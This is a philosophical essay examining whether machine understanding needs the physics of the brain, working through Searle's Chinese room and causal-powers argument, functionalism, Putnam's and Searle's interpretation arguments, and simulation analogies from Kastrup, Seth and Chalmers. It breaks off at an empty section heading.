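# Does machine understanding require the physics of the brain? The search for a mechanism

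## What the objection says, and the ideas it uses

The brain-physics objection is that a computer could not understand anything by running a program, because understanding needs physical processes of the kind found in brains. Its best-known source is the work of the American philosopher John Searle. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) starts by discussing a program that answers questions about short stories.

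In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Anyone asked whether he ate the hamburger will say no, although the story never mentions eating. Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written programs that could also answer such questions. The programs used a representation of the sort of thing people know about restaurants to fill in what the story left out. If the man is instead pleased with the hamburger and leaves a large tip, both a person and the program will answer yes.

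Searle claimed that only the person understands the story. He meant that the program doesn't understand it at all, not just that it understands poorly, the way he understood German less well than English. He thought this was true of any program on any computer, not just Schank's, and he argued for it with the Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules for matching shapes.

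### Aboutness, and three senses of "understanding"

According to Searle, the program lacks intentionality, the property of being about something. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, give the example of a belief about an iceberg, which is not itself about anything. Desires, hopes and fears also have intentionality, but a vague anxiety about nothing in particular does not. The word misleads many readers because it seems to refer to doing things on purpose. An intention to act does have intentionality, but so does the memory of a holiday, and the entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) describes the connection with intending as only peripheral.

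Aboutness differs from physical relations such as sitting. A person can want a two-ton diamond even if none exists, but can't sit on one unless it does. If Jones is the Mad Strangler, anyone sitting next to Jones is sitting next to the Mad Strangler, but a man can hope that Jones will marry his sister without hoping that the Mad Strangler will. Hoping something about someone is harder to describe in terms of physics than sitting next to them. This is partly why it is hard to say what a physical process would have to do to produce aboutness.

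Sentences and pictures are also about things, but many philosophers think their aboutness comes from people. The ink marks "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" are about Napoleon because people who have beliefs about him use them to talk about him. Philosophers call this derived intentionality, and contrast it with the original intentionality that beliefs are supposed to have on their own.

People mean three things by "understanding". The first is competence, which includes giving the right answers, drawing the right inferences and following instructions. The second is content, which here means having states that are about hamburgers and restaurants in their own right, without needing an outside reader to interpret them. The third is a conscious grasp of meaning, such as the experience of a sentence in a half-learned language suddenly making sense. This third sense involves what philosophers call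 phenomenal consciousness. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard definition, that a system is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that system.

Dennett and Haugeland describe a possible case of competence without content, in which someone loads an encyclopedia into a computer and turns its index into a question-answering system. When a user asks about Napoleon's exile, the system answers "Elba". It is competent within its range, but on the common view its data are about Napoleon only because people wrote them and use them for their own purposes, as with the printed volumes. Dennett and Haugeland say that many people find this reasoning persuasive, but deny that it is an argument. The system may also have no experience of anything. By contrast, a woman who read the hamburger story in the afternoon and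 is in dreamless sleep by midnight still believes that the man left without eating. Her belief is still about the man, though she is not experiencing anything. If that description is right, she has content without conscious grasp.

The distinction between content and consciousness may not be right. Some philosophers, including Searle in later work, hold that states such as beliefs have an experiential character of their own, and some versions of that idea make the two hard to separate. The distinction is still worth keeping, because arguments about one sense of understanding are easily mistaken for arguments about another. Searle's 1980 paper is about content. He granted that a machine could be competent, even that its answers could be indistinguishable from a native speaker's, and he remarked that his desk adding machine could calculate but had no intentionality. Campero and colleagues,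 like many recent writers, discuss consciousness. An argument that computers cannot be conscious counts against conscious grasp, but it counts against content only if someone also shows that content depends on consciousness.

### One gate, two materials

Defenders of machine understanding usually begin from the fact that the same program can run on very different materials. An AND gate, for example, has two inputs and one output, and the output is on only when both inputs are on. An engineer can make one by placing two transistors in a row, so that current gets through only if both conduct. Two valves in a row do the same job for a fluid such as air or water. The air-powered computer featured in Physics World's *Air powered computers make a comeback* uses such a pair of valves to control air.

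People have built working arithmetic circuits this way. Make's *Glen Anderson’s created an analog computer that uses water* describes Anderson's water "transistor", in which a floating ping-pong ball controls the flow. He used 65 of them to add pairs of four-bit numbers, such as 9 and 12. The only obvious limits on building larger circuits are time and plumbing. The engineer Preston made NOT, AND and OR gates from soft valves and pressurised air. He says in Harvard University's *A rubber computer eliminates the last hard components from soft robots* that with these gates one could replicate any behaviour of an electronic computer.

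A program is a set of instructions, which does nothing until a physical system carries it out. In the idealised form that early theorists of the mind borrowed from Alan Turing, every instruction has the form "if the machine is in state *S*<sub>i</sub> and receives input *I*<sub>j</sub>, it goes into state *S*<sub>k</sub> and produces output *O*<sub>l</sub>". A running implementation is a physical system whose states follow one another in that pattern, and matching the pattern once by chance is not enough. A device that gives 9 for 3 × 3 is a multiplier only if it would also have given 12 for 3 × 4, and so on for the other inputs it is meant to handle.

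But even a reliable device's states can be read in more than one way. Campero and colleagues discuss a gate that works with two voltages. The left half of this table shows how the gate behaves, and the right half gives two ways of reading the voltages as 0s and 1s.

| Input a | Input b | Output | Reading 5 V as 1 | Reading 0 V as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
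| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

On one reading the device is an AND gate, and on the other it is an OR gate, whose output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1. The voltages are the same on both readings, and only how someone uses the output favours one over the other. Searle and the philosopher Hilary Putnam concluded from similar considerations that which program any physical thing is running depends on how an observer interprets it. Others, including David Chalmers and Gualtiero Piccinini, reply that the device's causal organisation determines the program well enough, once we consider what the device would do across the whole range of inputs.

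### Roles, realisers and functionalism

The transistor gate and the water gate have the same functional role. A functional role is what a state or component does in relation to inputs, outputs and other states. The realiser is the physical thing that performs the role, which is a pair of transistors in the first gate and a pair of valves in the second.

Functionalism is the view that something is a mental state of a certain type because of the role it plays, whatever it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simplified example. Pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce anxiety, a belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire for the state to end, and (unless some stronger desire interferes) wincing or moaning. In humans, the firing of certain nerve fibres might play this role. If a silicon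 state played the same role in a Martian, then on this view the Martian would be in pain too.

Functionalists disagree about which of the two *is* the pain. Most seem to identify pain with being in some state or other that plays the role. But some identify pain in humans with the nerve activity itself, in which case the Martian and the human are in different states that play the same role.

A kind of thing is multiply realisable if physical systems that differ in relevant ways could each make up an instance of it. Logic gates clearly qualify. *Multiple Realizability* (Polger, 2024) gives memory as a possible example from biology, since humans remember using the hippocampus and bees using quite different structures called mushroom bodies. Putnam argued in 1967 that hunger and pain must also be multiply realisable, because mammals, reptiles and molluscs presumably all have them despite having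 very different brains.

Recent critics have re-examined the biological examples and found several of them weaker than they looked. Experimenters redirected the optic nerves of some ferrets into the auditory cortex, the part of the brain that normally handles sound, and the ferrets could still see. They became a favourite example of two kinds of tissue supporting the same capacity. But the rewired ferrets saw much worse than ordinary ones, and their auditory cortex had developed some of the anatomy of visual cortex, so perhaps the capacity was not quite the same and the tissue was not so different. Engineers design gates so that the material will not matter, but nobody designed the brain that way, and the water adder does not show whether understanding is as independent of its material as addition is.

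Computational functionalism is the view that having the right computational organisation is enough for having a mind, whatever the material. Campero and colleagues, who state the view for consciousness in particular, point out that "organisation" is ambiguous. Bubble sort and merge sort, for example, put the same list in order by different methods. They are equivalent if organisation means only the mapping from inputs to outputs, but not if it means the steps in between. In the second sense, a machine could match a person's answers to every question about the hamburger and still have the wrong organisation. Many computational functionalists mean the steps, so they need not accept that a good enough performance shows that a machine has a mind.

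### Three strengths of the objection

The strongest version of the objection is that understanding requires brain tissue. The psycho-physical identity thesis, a view from the 1950s, seems to imply this. It identifies each type of mental state with a type of neural state, much as chemists identify water with H<sub>2</sub>O. It appears to follow that a creature with a brain unlike ours could not share our beliefs or sensations, however similar its behaviour. Some philosophers now think the thesis is more permissive than this. The brain-tissue requirement rules out digital computers in principle, whatever program they run, and also rules out the silicon Martian.

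Searle required only causal powers equal to those of the brain. A thing's causal powers are what it can bring about because of its physical make-up and organisation. He allowed that Martians might have intentionality even if their brains were made of different stuff, and he compared the question with whether something with a different chemistry from chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. He also expected that an artificial machine with a nervous system sufficiently like ours would think.

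The equivalent-powers version is harder to apply to digital computers. It rules out, in principle, a machine that understands *solely because* it runs the right program. It does not by itself rule out a computer that understands, since a computer is also a physical object with powers of its own. Searle even answered yes when he asked himself whether a digital computer could think, reasoning that human beings think and can be described as running any number of programs. To exclude digital computers altogether, a defender of this version has to add that their hardware lacks the relevant powers. Searle thought it obvious that stones, toilet paper, wind and water pipes are the wrong kind of stuff, but whether silicon chips are too depends on what the relevant powers are.

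Another version of the objection is that understanding needs brain-like hardware in practice, for engineering reasons. The right organisation might be enough for understanding but impractically slow or complex to achieve on ordinary chips. The water computer illustrates the difficulty. Water can do logic, but Rutgers University's *Lecture 5 Quotes* estimates that a hydraulic copy of a microchip with several million transistors would cover about a square kilometre. Someone who holds this practical version can be a computational functionalist, and does not rule out any digital computer in principle.

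Campero and colleagues stress that, in the case of consciousness, rejecting computational functionalism is therefore a separate step from ruling out digital machines. Someone can hold that consciousness depends on something physical beyond computation, and still allow that digital hardware might have what is needed. Someone can also accept that the right computation is enough but insist that it must be analog, with physical magnitudes directly representing other magnitudes, and so deny consciousness to every digital machine.

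To assess the objection at any of these strengths, we need a mechanism, meaning a specific physical process in the brain and an account of how it contributes to understanding and why a computer running a program could not make the same contribution. The contribution could be to competence, content or conscious grasp.

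## Searle's argument from the causal powers of the brain

The Chinese room is one part of a longer argument about brains. Searle set out the whole argument in the abstract of his 1980 paper. Slightly simplified, it runs:

1. Certain brain processes are sufficient for intentionality. (He assumes this as an empirical fact.)
2. Running a program is never by itself sufficient for intentionality. (Most of the paper defends this claim.)
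3. So the brain cannot produce intentionality just by running a program. (This follows strictly from 1 and 2.)
4. Anything that can produce intentionality must have causal powers equal to the brain's. (He meant this to be a trivial consequence of 1.)
5. So nobody could create intentionality artificially just by designing programs. Whatever they built would also need powers equal to the brain's. (He derives this from 2 and 4.)

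Most of the debate has been about whether a program could be enough for understanding. But the claim about equal causal powers matters at least as much to the brain-physics objection, because only that claim concerns what a machine would need to share with a brain.

### The room

To show that no program is enough for understanding, Searle imagined himself locked in a room. People outside pass in three batches of Chinese writing: a script (Schank's word for background knowledge about things like restaurants), then a story, then some questions about the story. Searle doesn't know what the batches are and sees only squiggles. The program is a set of rules in English for matching the squiggles by shape and handing certain ones back. In time he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that nobody outside could tell his answers from a native speaker's.

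The same people also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. The two sets of answers look equally good from outside. But the man knows that the English story is about a hamburger, and he has no idea what the Chinese one is about. If running the program were enough for understanding, he would understand the Chinese story, since he runs the program as well as any computer could.

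Many people respond that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle called this the systems reply. He answered that the man could memorise the rules and symbols and do all the work in his head, even outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese.

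This answer assumes that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing in him does. A defender of the systems reply can say instead that the man now contains two largely separate systems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle thought that the two were not even remotely alike, because the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". But this describes what the *man* knows about the Chinese symbols. The dispute is over whether the memorised rules and records, working together, amount to something that knows more than he does, and his honest report that he understands no Chinese can't settle it.

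Searle also complained that the only reason to believe in this extra Chinese speaker is that the answers are good, and that the thought experiment was meant to put this kind of evidence in question. He was right that good answers don't show that the system understands, though the man's ignorance doesn't show that it fails to. Hauser (1997), in *Searle's Chinese Box*, also doubts the story itself. Anyone who worked through such a program on paper would be far too slow to hold a conversation, and anyone who did it from memory would almost certainly make mistakes that ruined the output. If a person somehow managed it, it is unclear what the experience would be like. We feel sure about the man because we picture an ordinary person doing a dull clerical job, which is nothing like the real task.

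Another reply connects the man to a robot. Some of his Chinese symbols come from the robot's television camera, and some of the symbols he hands out drive its legs. Searle thought that this added no understanding, because the man would still only be matching shapes. He also pointed out that people who appeal to the robot have conceded that cognition is more than symbol manipulation.

Searle extended his argument to neural networks in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (Scientific American, January 1990). He replaced the room with a gym full of English speakers who know no Chinese and who together do the work of the nodes and connections in a network. He argued that the gym is no improvement on the room, because a serial machine can carry out any computation that a parallel machine can. But that equivalence covers only which outputs a machine can compute from which inputs. Many computational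 functionalists also care about the steps in between, and one man working through rules in sequence doesn't take the same steps as a thousand men working at once.

### Water pipes for synapses

The reply that bears most directly on physics came from people at Berkeley and MIT. Suppose we replace the program's restaurant scripts with a simulation of the actual sequence of neuron firings at the synapses of a native Chinese speaker answering the same questions. If we deny that this machine understands the story, it is hard to see why we should say the speaker does.

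Searle called this an odd thing for a believer in AI to say, since the appeal of the approach had been that one could learn how the mind works without learning how the brain works. He then changed the thought experiment so that the man operates an elaborate set of water pipes. When Chinese symbols come in, the man looks up in his English rule book which valves to open and shut. Each connection corresponds to a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain, and the right sequence of valves produces the answer. Neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. Searle argued that the two together don't understand it either, because the man could memorise the layout and do all the "firings" in his imagination without understanding Chinese.

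Searle argued that the program copies the wrong things about the brain. It copies the formal structure of the neuron firings but leaves out the brain's causal properties, by which he meant "its ability to produce intentional states". This is the closest he comes to describing what a program lacks, but he describes it only by its effect, so saying that the pipes lack this ability just repeats the claim that they don't understand.

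The pipes have causal powers of some kind, since opening a valve makes water flow, and the flow changes the pressure further along. They differ from a brain in material and speed. If the man has to look up every valve, the pipes also don't drive one another as neurons do, because he and his book do part of the work. A set of pipes that ran without him would match the brain's organisation more closely. We might still feel sure that it understood nothing, but we could no longer base that on the ignorance of someone inside. Searle doesn't say which of these differences matters.

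Searle also considered a robot with a brain-shaped computer in its head, which simulates every synapse and behaves just like a person. He agreed that we would find it irresistible to credit this robot with intentionality as long as we knew nothing more about it, but said we should stop once we learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour. We credit apes and dogs with intentionality, he said, partly because we can see that they are made of similar stuff to ourselves. This is a sensible rule of thumb about evidence, since similar stuff probably does similar things. But we can follow it without knowing which features of the stuff produce intentionality, and it doesn't help us judge an unfamiliar material.

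### Which materials might work

Searle allowed that a mind might be made of unfamiliar materials. His examples were Martians with a different chemistry and an artificial nervous system with its own axons and dendrites. He also considered the reply that engineers will one day build devices with whatever causal processes intentionality turns out to need. He said he had no real objection to this, but insisted that anyone who called such devices a success for AI had given up the interesting claim that mental processes are computations.

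Searle went further in the 1990 article, writing that for all we know a thinking machine could be made of silicon chips or vacuum tubes. He called the question of whether only biological systems can think "up for grabs" and denied ever having tried to prove that a computer cannot think. Whitmer, in *Intentionality, Artificial Intelligence and the Causal Powers of the Brain*, quotes him as saying that we could test empirically whether someone repairing a damaged brain could reproduce the basis of intentionality in silicon. It is not obvious how the test would go, because a patient who answered questions normally afterwards would show competence, which Searle held can exist without intentionality.

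The argument is meant to show that running a program isn't enough for understanding, but it doesn't identify any property of neurons that would be enough. Searle acknowledged this, writing that his own claim about equal powers "says nothing about the mechanisms".

Searle came closest to giving a mechanism when he discussed thirst, which is very different from understanding a story. He reported that certain neuron firings in the hypothalamus cause at least some kinds of thirst, and that a peptide called angiotensin II causes those firings. But neurons fire all over the brain without making anyone thirsty. The example doesn't explain why these particular firings produce thirst, or why the same pattern of activity in another material would not.

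Whitmer accepts Searle's argument in full and tries to specify the causal powers it refers to. He proposes that the parts of a substitute brain would have to interact electrically, in a way analogous to neurons. He then allows that magnetic or optical interaction might work just as well. He finally grants that we may not yet be able to describe these powers, except to say that some mechanism must underlie them.

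### From "sufficient" to "necessary"

Searle thought it trivial that if brains suffice for intentionality, anything else that produces it must have powers equal to the brain's. MacQueen (1990), in *Not a trivial consequence*, a commentary on Searle's 1980 paper, disputed the word "trivial". Searle (1990) replied in *The causal powers of the brain*, subtitled "The necessity of sufficiency". The problem is that brains can be sufficient for an effect without any particular feature of brains being necessary for it.

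Whether the step is trivial depends on what "equal causal powers" means, and Hauser works through the options. If it means only the power to produce intentionality, the step is trivially correct, since whatever produces intentionality must be able to produce it. But then we can't say that computers lack this power until we have settled whether they have intentionality, which was the original question.

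Suppose instead that it means powers equal to the brain's in every respect. Computers plainly lack those, but now the step is invalid. Hauser compares it with an argument about atomic bombs. Atomic explosions cause death, but it doesn't follow that anything that causes death must have the powers of an atomic bomb, or that dynamite is harmless.

Searle seems to have wanted something in between. He compared his claim to the point that an electric engine needs at least the power output of a petrol engine to drive a car as fast. The comparison is attractive because we can measure an engine's power on a test bench before we put it in a car, but we have no such measure for minds. Hauser grants for the sake of argument that mental power exists and that in brains it depends on chemistry, much as a petrol engine's horsepower depends on its displacement and compression ratio. An electric motor has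 neither, yet it still produces horsepower. So even if scientists discovered that brains produce mental power chemically, they would not have shown that a computer couldn't produce it some other way.

Hauser, who makes this criticism, believes that even pocket calculators have mental properties, but his logical point doesn't depend on that belief. For example, an artificial heart has to pump blood, but it doesn't have to contain muscle.

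Searle may have intended only the trivial reading, in which case the step is fine and readers who take it to rule out silicon are mistaken. But he himself used the step to rule out materials such as stones and water pipes, and the trivial reading is too weak for that. Almost all that remains of his final conclusion comes from the claim about programs. If programs never suffice, then designing programs won't be enough. An engineer can't apply the further requirement that a machine duplicate the brain's causal powers until someone explains what those powers are.

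### The luminous room

The argument therefore depends again on the claim about programs, which Searle restated in 1990 as a short derivation. He started from three premises: programs are purely formal, consisting of syntax (the shapes of symbols and the rules for combining them); human minds have contents, or semantics; and syntax by itself is neither constitutive of nor sufficient for semantics. He concluded that programs are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for minds.

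Churchland and Churchland replied in *Could a Machine Think?*, a companion article in the same issue of Scientific American, that Searle's premise about syntax already contains nearly everything he wanted to prove. The researchers he was criticising were betting that the right internal manipulation of symbols, properly connected to inputs and outputs, would produce the same cognitive states that people have. Simply asserting that syntax cannot suffice assumes that they are wrong without showing it.

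Churchland and Churchland illustrated the point with a parallel argument from an imaginary critic, writing shortly after James Clerk Maxwell suggested in 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The critic argues that electricity and magnetism are forces, that the essential property of light is luminance, and that forces by themselves are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for luminance. The critic concludes that electricity and magnetism are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for light. To support the premise about forces, the critic describes a man pumping a bar magnet up and down in a dark room. According to Maxwell, the man is making electromagnetic waves, so he ought to be making light, but the room is pitch black.

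Maxwell was right, and the magnet does produce waves of the same kind as light. But the man moves it too slowly, by a factor of about 10<sup>15</sup>, so the wavelength is far too long and the intensity far too weak for human eyes. The critic took the darkness as evidence about the nature of light, when it showed only that people can't see the waves from a magnet moved so slowly. Churchland and Churchland think the Chinese room misleads us in the same way, because we know so little about meaning that we have no idea what its presence in such a system would look like.

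Churchland and Churchland agreed that the room doesn't understand Chinese, and they expected classical symbol-processing programs to fail because of their architecture. But they questioned how Searle could claim to know that no program would ever suffice. I think this objection succeeds, but it gives no positive reason to believe that a program *could* suffice. Physicists eventually accepted Maxwell's proposal because electromagnetic waves and light turned out to behave alike in systematic ways. Nobody has a comparable theory of how symbol manipulation could produce aboutness.

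Searle's article suggests how he would resist the comparison. He warned readers not to think of syntax as a physical phenomenon with undiscovered causal powers, like electromagnetic radiation. Electromagnetic waves have physical properties, so they could turn out to be light, but the 0s and 1s in a program have no physical properties of their own, because almost anything can serve as a 0 or a 1.

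This is a good point about programs in the abstract, but the candidate for understanding is a running program, which is a physical process with effects. Hauser argues that being in operation is not a syntactic property, so the premise that programs are purely formal is false of running programs. He also finds a gap in the logic, because some formal systems have no meaning, such as the uninterpreted calculi taught in logic classes, but it doesn't follow that running programs of the right kind have none. Searle can close this gap by appealing directly to the Chinese room, which features a running program. His conclusion then rests entirely on the thought experiment, and the derivation adds little.

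### A wall that runs WordStar

Searle could also respond by denying that a running machine has any syntax of its own. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, an address given about a decade after the 1980 paper, Searle (2002) presents this as a separate argument that he should have seen earlier. The Chinese room was supposed to show that semantics is not intrinsic to syntax, and he now claimed that syntax is not intrinsic to physics.

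We define carburettors and thermostats by the physical effects they produce, so we can't make them out of just any material. According to Searle, we define computers by an assignment of 0s and 1s, which we can assign to anything. He said that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern of molecular movements in the wall had the same structure as the program. A big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs.

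If this is right, it is a more serious problem for computational functionalism than the Chinese room is. Computational functionalism holds that whether something has a mind depends on what it computes. If what it computes depends on someone's interpretation, then so does whether it has a mind, and the interpreter would already need to have a mind.

For example, a program might have two states, A and B. A tap switches it from one to the other, and without a tap it stays in the same state. Someone then taps a wall on some schedule. The wall's molecules are never in quite the same arrangement twice, so we can call its successive physical states w0 to w4 and label each one A or B afterwards.

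| Second | Input | Program's state | Wall's state | Label we give it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | A | w0 | A |
| 1 | tap | B | w1 | B |
| 2 | no tap | B | w2 | B |
| 3 | tap | A | w3 | A |
| 4 | tap | B | w4 | B |

With these labels, the wall has gone through the program's states in the right order. We could have chosen labels to match any other two-state program.

But a program also fixes what would have happened with different inputs. If someone had tapped in second 2, the program would have gone from B to A. The wall would have gone from w1 into some arrangement that never occurred, and our labels don't cover it. By contrast, if we label a pull-cord lamp's "on" state A and its "off" state B in advance, and treat each pull as a tap, the lamp will match the program for this sequence of pulls, for the other fifteen possible sequences of the same length, and for longer ones too.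 Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, credit David Chalmers with this kind of reply. Whether a system implements a program depends on the whole structure of its possible transitions, not only the path it actually takes.

If every tap leaves some trace in the wall, then each of the sixteen sequences leads to different physical states, and a determined mapmaker could label all of them too. But he would have to work out for himself what the program does in each case, because the wall would hold only a record of the taps. So the requirement about other inputs probably needs to be supplemented, for example by a rule that separate parts of the program's state must correspond to separate parts of the machine that act on one another.

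Searle expected something like this. He thought that a tighter definition, with conditions on the causal relations among program states, would probably stop walls from counting as running every program, but he didn't think it would help. He allowed that someone might discover in his brain a pattern of events with the same structure as the text editor vi. He held that the pattern would be a computation only if somebody used it or treated it as one. In the same way, an object found in nature might be shaped like a chair, but it functions as a chair only for people who regard it or use it as one.

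A functionalist can give up the word "computation", because she needs only the pattern of causal relations, and Searle granted that we might discover patterns in a brain. He also objected that a pattern has no causal powers beyond those of the medium it occurs in. When we say that a key produced a certain result because the machine was running the text editor vi, he thought, the explanation works only because of a programmer's intentions. This seems wrong to me, because the machine would respond to the key in the same way even if no one remembered who wrote vi. And Searle himself explained thirst by neuron firings, even though a neuron's firing has no causal powers beyond those of the molecules involved.

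Ma and Kanai propose two conditions that a computational property must meet for a system to have it regardless of any interpreter. First, the property must stay the same under any renaming of the system's variables that doesn't change its behaviour, as a triangle's angles stay the same when we swap the x and y axes. Second, the property must depend on parts that constrain one another, and it must show up in how the system responds when someone interferes with those parts.

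Ma and Kanai illustrate the conditions by comparing a small network, whose activity settles into stored patterns, with a lookup table that gives the same outputs. If the network's activity is pushed slightly off a stored pattern, it returns to that pattern. If it is pushed further, it settles into a different one. Nothing similar happens when the table's intermediate states are disturbed. The network meets the conditions in a minimal way and the table doesn't, though Ma and Kanai don't suggest that the network is conscious.

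On their account, arguments like Searle's confuse naming a state with finding out what it does. For example, the gate works as an AND gate on one reading of its voltages and as an OR gate on the other. Neither reading is wrong, and the gate behaves the same on both. But it would be wrong to claim that its output stays at 5 volts when one input drops to 0 volts, which anyone can check with a voltmeter.

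This helps computational functionalism less than its supporters might hope. Someone still has to decide where the system ends, how to divide up its possible states and which interventions to consider. Ma and Kanai reply that experiments constrain these choices, because a bad division leads to false predictions, but they don't claim that the system alone settles them. They also admit that the available methods for finding the right level of detail can disagree. Their conditions are necessary for a computational property to matter to consciousness, but many structures meet them, and the conditions don't identify which of those structures matter. It is also unclear how the proposal would help with content, since a system could meet both conditions without any of its states being about hamburgers. And Ma and Kanai leave open whether the property that matters for consciousness is found at the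 level of biochemistry, in which case digital machines lack it, or at a coarser level of organisation that those machines might share.

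## Simulated rainstorms, simulated kidneys and simulated minds

Near the end of his 1980 paper, Searle gave another reason for thinking that programs don't understand. Nobody supposes that a computer simulation of a five-alarm fire will burn the neighbourhood down, or that a simulated rainstorm will leave us drenched. So why, he asked, would anyone suppose that a simulation of understanding understands anything? He added that a computer can run through the formal steps of lactation or photosynthesis, but nobody expects it to produce milk or sugar.

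Bernardo Kastrup, a philosopher and computer engineer, writes in *The lunacy of 'machine consciousness'* that he could simulate kidney function on his iMac, accurately down to the molecular level, and no sane person would expect the iMac to urinate on his desk. He finds it peculiar that people who see this so easily still think a simulation of a brain's information flow might become conscious.

Kastrup is arguing about consciousness and Searle about content, but the comparison has the same structure in both cases:

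1. A simulated rainstorm wets nobody, a simulated fire burns nothing, and a simulated kidney makes no urine.
2. In general, no computer simulation of a process is an instance of that process.
3. A computer that answers questions about a story by running a program is only simulating understanding.
4. So the computer doesn't understand the story.

Everyone accepts the examples in the first line, but they support the conclusion only when combined with the general premise in the second line. Without that premise, someone could agree that simulated storms are dry and still hold that understanding is a different sort of thing. Kastrup's essay in Scientific American's *Sentient Robots, Conscious Spoons and Other Cheerful Follies* contains the general premise almost word for word: "the mere emulation of a phenomenon isn't the phenomenon".

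### Simulations that do the real thing

The general premise is false. Suppose a programmer writes a detailed simulation of a pocket calculator. A user clicks the simulated keys to enter 9 + 12, and the simulated display shows 21. It may be unclear whether a pocket calculator really adds or whether people add by using it, but the simulated calculator does whatever the real one does with numbers.

Sorting works the same way. If a computer simulates each step of another machine putting a list of names in order, the names end up in order. An emulator for an old games console imitates the console's processor and other chips so that a laptop can run the original games, and someone who finishes a game on the emulator has actually finished it.

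Chess is a more interesting case, because some of Searle's supporters have used it to support him. In *The chess room*, a commentary published with Searle's paper, Puccetti imagined a man from a culture without chess who sits at a console that shows only letters and numbers. The man plays chess without knowing what it is, by following instructions for comparing numerical scores and pressing the right combinations. Puccetti assumed that chess programs play chess, and denied only that they understand it. He cited an endgame in which the program CHESS 4.5 had only its king left and could force a draw by capturing its opponent's last pawn. At first the program rated the right move barely above the others. It found the capture by searching three half-moves ahead, but in a tournament it would have gone on to search about twelve, because it couldn't detect that a game with only kings left is a draw.

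This is a fair complaint about how little that program understood. But its games were real, with wins and losses, whereas a simulated rainstorm produces no rain. A program may well be able to play chess without understanding it, just as competence can exist without content. The general premise covers both playing and understanding, and it is wrong about playing.

Chess programs also cast doubt on the claim that a question-answering computer is only *simulating* understanding. CHESS 4.5 chose its moves by its own methods, without modelling anybody's brain, so it would be odd to say that it simulated a chess player rather than played chess. A program can likewise answer questions about a story in which a hamburger is burned without modelling a person who has read it, so if the program doesn't understand the story, the reason can't be that it is a simulation.

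Searle didn't hold the general premise. In his reply to the commentaries, he wrote that anything can have a formal simulation, and that whether the simulation duplicates the causal features of the original is an empirical question in each case. He discussed an example from John Haugeland, in which a coating on a Chinese speaker's neurons stops them from firing, and a tiny demon stimulates each neuron as if the firing had gone ahead. Searle accepted that the speaker would still understand Chinese. He said that a "simulation" will reproduce the effects if it works at a low enough level to reproduce the causes rather than merely describe them.

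So Searle needed a separate argument that a program only describes the causes of understanding, and he used the Chinese room. The rainstorm example illustrates his conclusion but gives no further reason to believe it.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks that consciousness probably depends on being alive. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, he writes that a simulation of digestion digests nothing, and that simulating a thing on a computer doesn't create it unless the thing is itself a computational process. He concludes that a simulated brain would be conscious only if consciousness is a matter of computation. Most computational functionalists would agree with that, so Seth's case depends on his other arguments that consciousness is not a matter of computation.

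### Which properties survive a change of material

David Chalmers has proposed a way to tell the two kinds of case apart. A system's causal organisation is the pattern formed by its parts, the states they can be in, and how each part's state affects the states of the others. An organisational invariant is a property that survives any change of material that preserves this pattern. According to Chalmers, a simulation of something is also an instance of it exactly when being that kind of thing is an organisational invariant.

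To apply the criterion, we imagine replacing a system's parts and check whether the property is still there. If we replaced every parcel of air and water in a storm with a bead on a wire, and the beads pushed one another around in the same pattern, nothing would get wet. If we replaced the enzymes and food in a stomach with counters that interacted in the same way, no food would be broken down. Addition survives a change of parts, as Glen Anderson's water circuit shows.

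| Property | What has to happen | Organisational invariant? |
|---|---|---|
| Wetness | A liquid has to cling to a surface | No |
| Digestion | Food has to break down into substances the body can absorb | No |
| Addition | Inputs standing for numbers have to lead to an output standing for their sum | Yes |
| Understanding, as competence | The system has to give the right answers and draw the right inferences | Yes, or very nearly |
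| Understanding, as content | The system's states have to be about things in their own right | Disputed |
| Understanding, as conscious grasp | There has to be something it is like to grasp the meaning | Disputed |

The criterion applies only to simulations that reproduce the organisation of the original. A program that predicts rain from a table of past weather does not reproduce the organisation of a storm, and a stored list of answers does not reproduce the organisation of a person who understands a story.

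More importantly, the criterion doesn't identify which properties are organisational invariants. We can classify wetness and addition because we know what each involves, but we don't know what content and conscious grasp involve, so people who disagree about machine understanding will fill in the last two rows differently. The computer scientist Robert Wilensky made much the same point in 1980, noting that a simulation keeps some properties of the original and loses others, and that someone who simulates a storm by spraying water from a hose does get things wet. If understanding is physical, like rain, he wrote, then preserving its logical properties won't preserve its nature, but if it is essentially a logical or symbolic activity, preserving them is enough.

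Wilensky thought that ordinary usage favoured the second option. A good simulation could fool most people into thinking that a computer understood them, whereas no simulation of photosynthesis would fool anyone into thinking that it had made sugar. But this difference may only reflect how we test for each, since we look for sugar directly but check for understanding by asking questions. A good enough flight simulator might also fool a passenger into thinking that she was flying.

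Seth sees a contradiction in the hopes of people who want to upload their minds into very detailed simulations of their brains. He argues that needing so much detail suggests that something besides computation matters, in which case they are no more likely to exist inside the simulation than a hailstorm is to arise inside the computers of the UK's weather service. This doesn't follow, because the need for detail may show only that the brain's organisation is fine-grained, rather than that its material matters. Some emulators reproduce a console's timing down to single clock ticks because certain games go wrong otherwise, and people can still play the emulated games.

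### What a kidney does, and what a machine can do for it

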